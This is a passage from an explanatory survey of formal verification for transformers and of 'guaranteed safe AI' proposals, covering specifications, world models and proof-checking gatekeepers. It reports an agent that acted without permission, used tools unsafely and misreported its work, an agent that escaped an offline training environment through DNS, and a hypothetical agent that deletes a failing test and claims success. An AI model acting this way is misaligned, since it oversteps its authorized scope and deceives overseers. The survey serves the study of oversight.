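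In their experiments, adjustable bounds gave a larger proven distance than fixed ones in more than 85% of cases. The gains were modest. For three-layer models, the average distance rose from 0.130 to 0.142 on Yelp and from 0.271 to 0.279 on SST, while the time per check rose from at most 21 seconds to as much as 100. The models were the same size as those of 2020 because the available methods and graphics processors could not handle larger ones. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

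These regions also leave out many ordinary changes to a text. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that moving a word's embedding can represent replacing the word, but not inserting a word, deleting one or swapping two.

### How far proofs have reached on GPT-2

Ataei computed bounds separately for every attention head in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 heads each. The bounds hold for limited changes to the vectors that a head receives, and were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from CROWN. They bound how far a single head's output can move, but don't establish which word the model will write.

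Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to verify the output of the whole model. They let every number in the input embeddings change by up to 0.002 and checked whether the model's most likely next token stayed the same. For 45 of 50 inputs, that token stayed ahead of the other 19 of the 20 most likely tokens. For 20 of 50, it stayed ahead of the entire vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They know of no earlier check of a complete model this size.

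This result falls short of a proof in two ways. First, the region contains no text except the original, because a change of 0.002 is at most 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. Second, Zhang and colleagues replace the layers with a linear approximation plus an error term. They have a rigorous formula for the error, but they use a tighter estimate from random samples and double it for safety. They call their results sound, and attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, but the verifier could still accept a false property if the estimate is too low.

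Their strict proofs concern the first layer, which needs no such estimate. Earlier research had identified two heads in that layer, 1 and 10, that attend to an earlier occurrence of the same word. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences that repeat a name. With changes of up to 0.0005, head 10 provably kept its strongest attention on the same token in all 60 sentences, but head 1 did so in only one. Testing only the original sentences would not have revealed this difference.

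These first-layer proofs don't need softmax, because the token with the highest score also gets the highest weight. It is enough to prove that this token's score stays above all the others. Zhang and colleagues keep the products of query and key as quadratic expressions in the changes to the embeddings, instead of bounding them with linear functions, and add a bounded error for the preceding normalization step.

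For other questions, such as how much attention a head gives to certain tokens, they use the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The second interval alone allows a weight of up to 0.5, but the first weight is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, so the second can't exceed 0.3.

Larger models are still hard to verify, even one layer at a time. In the second layer of a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the method confirmed a stable focus in 41% of cases. Attacks ruled out stability in only 9%, so the true share could be as high as 91%. Each input took about 45 minutes, and these results again depend on the sampled estimate.

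### safeNLP: a box around a sentence

Verifying only a small classifier that works on the output of a language model avoids most of these difficulties. The safeNLP benchmark does this for two classifiers. One recognizes when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, a question that European law requires chatbots to answer truthfully. The other deals with medical questions, where a chatbot might give harmful advice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes how such classifiers could filter what users send to a larger system.

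The benchmark starts with a sentence from the class that the classifier should recognize, such as "Are you a robot?". Changing characters and words produces some variants, and the language model Vicuna produces others by paraphrasing. Sentence-BERT, a separate transformer, turns each variant into a vector, and the benchmark uses 30 numbers per sentence. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the variants.

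Nobody verified Sentence-BERT, and the classifier is smaller than an ACAS Xu network, with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters. The competition used 1,080 queries, each with a 20-second limit.

Each proof is therefore about vectors, which correspond only loosely to sentences. Suppose, in two dimensions, that three variants of a sentence have the vectors (0.1, 0.4), (0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5). The smallest box containing them runs from 0.1 to 0.3 in one direction and from 0.2 to 0.5 in the other. Its corner at (0.3, 0.5) may not correspond to any sentence, so the verifier may check impossible inputs or report a counterexample that no user could type. Another paraphrase may have the vector (0.35, 0.3), which lies outside the box, so the proof doesn't cover it. In 30 dimensions, a box has more than a billion corners, and its position depends on the variants somebody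 happened to generate.

A sentence with a different meaning can also fall inside the box. For example, "Do you build robots?" might have a vector close to that of "Are you a robot?", and a successful proof would then guarantee that the classifier mislabels the first question.

Casadio and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call the distance between sentences and their vectors the embedding gap. They propose measuring its effect by generating new variants of a sentence and counting how many fall into the verified regions. Their tool, ANTONIO, lets researchers change how they generate variants and draw regions. The count shows how much a proof covers for one way of rewriting sentences, but users may phrase their questions in other ways. A complete proof would have to include Sentence-BERT, whose attention is difficult to verify.

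### Which questions an algorithm can settle

A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a fixed maximum input length has finitely many inputs, so an algorithm could in principle try them all. GPT-2 has about 4 × 10³⁷ possible inputs of only eight tokens.

If the text's length has no limit, there may be no verification algorithm at all. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders, which read a whole text and give one answer. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every encoder in the form theorists usually study, whether the encoder accepts at least one text of any length. Finding a counterexample to a property is a question of this kind. Almost all questions of formal verification are undecidable for models that also write text, one token at a time, because these models can carry out very general computations.

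These results depend on idealized models. A real transformer stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits, which limits how finely attention can distinguish among many tokens. Sälzer and colleagues show that fixed precision makes the question decidable, but for some types of encoder it is still as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME, a class of problems whose solutions can be so long that even checking them takes exponential time. As with ReLU networks, this worst-case result doesn't rule out a quick proof for a particular model.

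Ataei proved that finding the largest possible output of a single attention head is NP-hard, even with two tokens, when the embeddings can vary within boxes. Once the scores can change by a certain constant amount, even approximating this maximum well is intractable in general. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find the exact maximum efficiently. It can also do so when each token comes from a given list of substitutes, even if the query varies.

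For a single attention head, replacing words with listed synonyms is easier to analyze than moving their embeddings within a box. This advantage doesn't extend to a whole model, because from the second layer on, each vector depends on all the words and no longer comes from a short list.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

All the proofs about sentences so far are local, meaning that they cover only a region around one text. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved lower bounds on a transformer's accuracy over all its possible inputs. The models in the paper read a short list of numbers and have to output the largest. The correct output of this task can be specified exactly for every input, which is rarely possible for language tasks.

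If each list has four numbers, each with 64 possible values, a program can run the model on all 16.8 million lists. This gives the exact accuracy, and the complete calculation is a proof, although a very long one. Each additional number in the list makes the proof 64 times longer.

A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the model works. In these models, an attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to into the output. A proof can examine groups of lists that share, for example, the same largest number. If the head gives this number enough weight even in the worst case, the model is right for the whole group, and there is no need to run the model on each list. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation of the model and returns a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy.

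The limit becomes looser because the worst case may combine effects that never occur together. Suppose the largest number is 40. The worst case may have the other positions drawing as much attention away from 40 as 39 would, while disturbing the output as much as 12 would. No number does both, so the model may be right on lists that the proof counts as failures. Calculating the effects of 12 and 39 separately would avoid this but make the proof longer.

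Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally gave looser limits, but among proofs of the same length, those based on a more accurate explanation of the network gave tighter limits. The researchers also suggested using this relationship to judge explanations, since an explanation of a network should make it possible to prove something about its accuracy with less work than trying every input.

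The main obstacle was the part of each weight matrix that the explanation leaves out. It looks like noise, and in practice its effects mostly cancel. A proof can't rely on this without examining the noise in detail, so it has to assume that all the deviations go in the wrong direction at once. Over several matrices in a row, the assumed errors accumulate until the bound is useless. Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors and suggest that researchers may have to accept arguments about typical cases instead of worst cases.

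The models had a single layer containing only attention, whereas ordinary transformers have other components too. Gross and colleagues also could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about how the head copies numbers. They learned nothing fundamentally new about the models from the proofs.

In a follow-up, Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proofs took about a third of the time needed to try every input, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The saving is small, and the task again has an exact specification.

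### Guarantees for large models

A verifier can avoid analysing attention if it only checks what a model writes in response to one fixed prompt. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so a program can calculate the probability of any particular answer by running the model. The verifier in *BEAVER* (2025) uses these values to bound the probability that the answer meets a given condition. As *Veriphi* (2026) notes, the condition must be prefix-closed, meaning that if a text meets it, so does every beginning of that text. "Never mentions Anna" is such a condition, because no later text can undo a mention of the name.

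Suppose the answer begins with "Sorry" with probability 0.7 and with "Anna" with probability 0.2. The second beginning breaks the condition, so the model meets it with probability at most 0.8. If the model stops after "Sorry" half the time, the complete answer "Sorry" has probability 0.35 and meets the condition. The probability of meeting the condition therefore lies between 0.35 and 0.8, and the verifier can narrow this range by extending the undecided beginnings. The procedure resembles branch and bound, with beginnings of texts in place of cases.

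These bounds don't depend on sampling, and the size of the model matters only because larger models take more computation to run. But each bound holds for a single prompt, and even a slight change in wording requires a new calculation. For long answers, the number of possible beginnings grows so quickly that much of the probability may remain undecided.

Statistical certificates cover many prompts at once. The tester chooses a probability distribution over prompts, draws a random sample, runs the model and counts the failures. If n independent prompts produce no failure, the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. A thousand prompts without a failure give a limit of about 0.3%. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million would take about three million prompts without a failure. The calculation is the same for a model of any size because it uses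 no information about the network's internals.

The limit applies only to prompts from the chosen distribution. People who want to make a model misbehave don't pick prompts at random, and they can reuse one that works. Even for ordinary use, a failure rate of 0.3% allows 3,000 failures in a million conversations. The certificate also depends on the judge that decides which answers count as failures, which is often another language model that can make mistakes.

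Similar methods exist for other networks. NNV, a tool in VNN-COMP 2025, can use conformal prediction, which estimates from a random sample the range that will contain a new output with a chosen probability. Its developers say this scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The same is true of randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label.

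A statistical certificate can also show that a model is unsafe. *Quantifying Risks in Multi-Turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (2025) generates random conversations in which each question is related in meaning to the one before, and calculates confidence intervals for the probability of a catastrophic answer. For the worst model tested, the lower limit reached 70%. The failures found are enough to show that the model is unsafe, even if the test missed other dangerous conversations.

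## Guaranteed safe AI: can a large model's behavior be specified?

Most proofs about image classifiers and transformers establish local robustness. People who worry about large language models want a different kind of guarantee, for example that a model never helps anyone build a biological weapon. Someone first has to state that requirement in a form that a verifier can check, so a faster verifier alone wouldn't be enough.

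### What a proof of local robustness is worth

Local robustness requires a network to classify all images near a given one the same way, but not necessarily correctly. If the network mistakes a particular stop sign for a speed limit sign, a proof of robustness around that image guarantees that it makes the same mistake on every nearby image.

Researchers often avoid this by testing only images that the network classifies correctly. A person has then confirmed the label of one image, and the proof extends that label to nearby images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If each can change by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the region contains at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, of all possible images. Nearly all possible images are noise, so this fraction understates the proof's value. But 8s written by two different people also differ by far more than 0.1 in many pixels, so a proof about one doesn't cover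 the other. The proof protects against an attacker who can only make small changes to that image, but it doesn't show whether the network recognizes 8s in general.

Some properties do cover all inputs. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives the example of fairness, which requires the network to treat two people alike if they differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex. This again compares the network with itself, so a network that rejects every applicant satisfies it. A specification that requires correct answers needs a source for them other than the network. For ACAS Xu, the lookup tables could be that source.

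### "Never gives usable help with a biological weapon"

The network is the easiest of the three parts of a verification query to supply for this requirement, but even here the word "never" is a problem. A language model usually picks each token at random, and softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible text, including a complete set of instructions for a weapon, also has a probability above zero. Unless the surrounding software excludes unlikely tokens, the requirement is false for every such model. Someone has to replace "never" with a maximum probability, such as one in a billion per conversation.

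The allowed inputs are harder to define. Someone can ask for dangerous help in any language, in code, as part of a story, or through a series of innocent-looking questions. These texts don't form a region of a vector space. As in safeNLP, a box around the embeddings of known examples contains points that match no text and misses paraphrases nobody thought of.

The alternative is to allow every text up to some maximum length as input. That set is easy to define, but the verifier no longer has the small input region that kept its bounds tight. The output condition alone must also distinguish help with a weapon from a biology lesson.

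The output condition for ACAS Xu compares five numbers, but no comparable test exists for text. A list of forbidden words would block textbooks and miss harmful instructions that use other words, so someone has to judge each answer. People can judge a sample, but a proof about all possible answers requires a criterion written as a formula or a program.

Even an expert often couldn't tell from the text alone whether an answer is usable help, because that depends on who reads it and what they do next. The same laboratory procedure may be useless to one reader and supply exactly what another was missing. Instructions with an error in the third step look like help but may not work, and two people can each obtain a harmless half of a procedure and then combine them. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes a similar point about misinformation. A chatbot's developers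 can't know whether a reader will post an answer online, use it in a speech or email it to a stranger, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

### Staying within an authorized scope

Requirements for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, may seem easier to specify because they concern actions. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long tasks with little supervision, in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done.

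Part of the requirement is easy to write down. "The agent may change files only in this folder" and "it may contact only these three servers" are exact rules, and an operating system can check every action against them. But users rarely give permission in this form. A user who asks an agent to fix a program that fails a test presumably allows it to edit the program. Whether it may also install a newer library, or email the colleague who wrote the test, depends on what the user would have wanted.

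A specification that forbids everything the user didn't mention would stop the agent at almost every step. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes this trade-off in a model that had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent that does nothing never exceeds its scope, so the specification must also define what counts as doing the task.

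### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of powerful AI systems provide a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components. A mathematical world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as computing time increases.

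Bak and Tran's search for ACAS Xu collisions already has this structure. Their assumptions about speeds and turns are the world model, the ban on near collisions is the specification, and the backward search is the verifier. The specification concerns collisions rather than advisories, so nobody has to decide which advisory is right in each situation. Dalrymple and colleagues want to do the same for AI systems in general.

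They rank possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide. The table shows three levels from each scale.

| Component | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
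| Specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a sound limit on failures, with a proof that people can read |

In principle, Reluplex is a level 9 verifier, which provides a sound limit without a readable proof. The ACAS Xu properties it proved are level 3 specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require a verifier of at least level 8, but even a strong verifier can't make up for a weak specification.

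Their eight examples of possible uses show how much the difficulty varies. One is a language model that translates C programs into Rust. The Rust program must do what the C program does, so the C program defines the right result. Another is a medical agent that must diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, with a model of the human body as its world model. These requirements describe what people want from a doctor, but they aren't yet conditions that a verifier could check.

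Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model. They also consider forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful. The verifier would then need a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs, and people would still disagree about borderline cases of harm. A measurable substitute for harm may work well in ordinary situations, but a system that optimizes for the substitute can satisfy it and still do harm.

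### When the world model is wrong

A proof about the world model applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property that holds in the model over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The guarantee therefore depends on ε, which has to be estimated from observation.

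Omitting something from a world model can be worse than modeling it inaccurately. Mint also reports that on September 20, 2026, OpenAI was training an agent in a supposedly offline environment when the agent reached a public chatbot. It did so through a gap in the handling of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. "No internet access" is a precise specification, but a proof based on a world model without DNS would not have prevented the agent from reaching the chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a system while it runs and having a safe way to shut it down. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours.

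People are especially hard to model. The world model can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, but the verifier then has to prove safety for every possibility. This can work for a self-driving car, because a pedestrian's running speed is limited. It is much harder to bound what readers might do with a chatbot's answer. If the world model allows them to do anything, almost every answer can lead to harm, and only a chatbot that never answers can be proved safe.

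Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because outsiders can then challenge the assumptions. They also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the verifier has to cover every output the system might produce. A system might also predict events well even though no one can turn its knowledge into a model that experts can audit.

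### Machines that demand a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to build the checks into the machines that could do damage. They start from proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in his 1998 thesis. A program comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification, and the computer can check the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro extend this to physical devices. A DNA synthesis machine would not operate without a proof of safety, and a graphics processor would not run uncertified AI programs.

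Finding a proof can require an enormous search, but checking one is quick. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. Even an untrustworthy AI system could therefore write both the program and the proof, as long as people can trust the checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the programs that carry proofs to be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models seem too messy to verify. They propose that networks discover useful algorithms and other AI tools convert these into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gives the example of a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its algorithm as a Python program, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Addition has an exact definition,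 but code extracted from a chatbot would be vastly larger, and there would still be no definition of the right answers.

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping them make it complete. They argue that no other approach can guarantee safety, and base this partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every statement true in all models has a proof. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI system may find that way.

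A proof of the theorem may exist but be far too long to find. The theorem is also about a mathematical description of the computer, and the physical machine can differ from that description. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

### Objections about traffic, viruses and machines

Some verification researchers raised the problems of specification and environment early. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) points out that a verifier needs a model of the environment as well as of the system. A device driver has a clear boundary with its environment, and the model can allow any environment behavior that follows a few rules. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. A model that allows too much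 would produce so many spurious counterexamples that verification would be useless.

They also suggest that a network that recognizes pedestrians may not need its own specification, because it is usually easier to specify the whole system. For example, one can require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object without mentioning recognition. While driving, the car should also monitor the assumptions its safety depends on, such as a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead can brake.

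Seshia later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which recommends the same approach. It suits systems whose failures are physical and measurable. With a chatbot, the whole system includes everyone who reads its answers, and the corresponding rule is that those answers harm nobody, which brings back the original problem. An assumption such as "this user has no access to a laboratory" would make a proof easier, but the chatbot cannot monitor whether it holds.

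Dickson doubts that anyone will soon obtain strong proofs about the physical world. He cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to rule out failures caused by bugs in the onboard software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore leave about 80% of the risk, and the tool didn't model any of that.

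He considers dangerous DNA even harder. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating it in a human body over several years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of a single cell with two billion atoms, and they chose an especially simple cell to make this possible.

A reader of Dickson's essay replied that the proposals include much narrower goals. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. If "certain" means a fixed list, the property concerns only strings of letters, and a verifier can check the synthesizer's software against it without simulating a body. The property doesn't cover pathogens that aren't on the list.

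Elsewhere in the paper, however, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a system that determines whether the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a limit. That would require a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, so Dickson's objection applies. A more cautious machine could refuse every sequence that experts haven't already found harmless. It would need no simulation but would block much legitimate research.

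Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a proof applies to the machine on the bench. The machine could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and inspecting every transistor is hardly practical. Users of an online chatbot can't even see which model is answering them.

### A second network as the judge

Xie and colleagues found a way to write "the car must brake for stop signs" without describing a stop sign. They train a second network, g, to recognize stop signs and use it in the specification for the driving network f:

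if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

Existing verifiers can handle this, because a single query encodes both networks as equations and ReLUs with the same input x. Xie and colleagues added the feature to Marabou without substantially changing its core.

Xie and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits and on ten types of German traffic signs. One property required f to give the right class whenever g recognizes that class. The verifier proved this for all the traffic-sign networks. For the digits, it ran out of time once and found counterexamples in every other case. The networks were tiny, with three hidden layers of 10 or 12 neurons, and the traffic-sign images were only 16 by 16 pixels. They believe that the low resolution explains the successful proofs.

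A proof of this kind shows that f brakes for every sign that g recognizes, so f can't miss more signs than g does. Only ordinary testing can show how many g misses. If g recognizes 97 of 100 signs in a test, the proof guarantees that f brakes for those 97, but not for the other three. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that both networks are less likely to miss the same signs. A counterexample may also result from an error in g, such as when g classifies a pattern of noise as a stop sign and f correctly doesn't brake.

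To exclude such patterns, Xie and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It usually reconstructs images well if they resemble its training data and badly otherwise, so the specification can be restricted to images with a small reconstruction error. In the experiments, they required f to be highly confident about all such images, and the verifier found counterexamples for every network.

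In the biological weapons example, g could be a classifier that recognizes usable help, and the requirement would be that no prompt makes the model write an answer that g flags. This is a proper verification query, though far beyond current verifiers for a large model. A proof would cover only the kinds of help that g recognizes. Attackers will look for usable answers that g doesn't flag, and training a model to satisfy g may teach it to write such answers. An autoencoder wouldn't help, because it would exclude the unusual prompts that attackers deliberately use.

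### A specification from the network's own neurons

Geng and others take the specification from the network under study. They look for neurons that are usually active or usually inactive when the network processes examples of a class. The specification covers all inputs that produce this pattern of activity.

In the network for |x|, the pattern "first ReLU active, second ReLU inactive" covers every positive number, while a box around x = 3 covers only nearby numbers. A pattern can therefore cover a much larger region than a local robustness property does. It also makes verification easier, because the verifier doesn't have to split cases for neurons whose state the pattern fixes.

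But the network now determines which inputs the specification covers. If it fails to detect faded stop signs, they may not produce the stop-sign pattern, and the proof doesn't apply to them. If a red balloon produces the pattern, the proof guarantees that the network will classify the balloon as a stop sign. A specification based on a pattern that accompanies requests for weapons would have the same weakness, since it would exclude any such request that the model fails to recognize.

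### Checking the output instead of the model

Sometimes a model's output has a precise specification even though the model doesn't. If a model writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, a small checker can accept or reject the pair. The model can be of any size and needn't be trustworthy, because the checker rejects any invalid proof.

A program written to meet a specification is only as good as that specification. Suppose a model is asked to write a sorting program, and the specification requires the output to be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but an operating system's specification is far longer, and people can easily overlook a missing condition.

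A verifier can check some plans in the same way. If a model proposes a schedule for a power grid, the verifier can use the grid's equations to show that no line exceeds its capacity. If the model proposes a drug trial, the trial's safety depends on how the patients' bodies react, so the verifier again needs a world model that nobody has. Most answers in ordinary language have no specification of either kind.

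The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved toward verifying outputs. Its Safeguarded AI program, which Dalrymple led at first, set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. One phase was to fund a team to develop the machine-learning capabilities for this, but ARIA canceled it shortly before applications closed. In November 2025, ARIA explained that it now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of these capabilities soon, and thought it would probably not have selected any team (ARIA, 2025).

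The program's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), moves the £18 million for that phase to tools for mathematical modeling and proof. Nora Ammann, who now directs the program, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The new goal is for AI agents to produce verified software, hardware and control systems on a large scale, starting with cybersecurity, before the program ends in late 2027.

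Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so the program is also developing ways for people to examine them. She lists as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in question, which was one of Dickson's objections.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page describes eight new projects with £22 million in funding. They will test whether AI can help prove the correctness of software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices and systems that contain AI agents. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker welcomes verified software of this kind but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. The speaker argues that replacing generally capable AI with verified tools would be uncompetitive.

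For an agent like GPT-6.1 Astra, verified containment could enforce the part of its authorized scope that can be specified exactly. For example, it could guarantee that the agent contacts only the servers on a list, however capable the agent is, provided that the proof covers every route out, including DNS. Within those limits, an agent asked to fix a failing program could still delete the test that the program fails and report that the program works.
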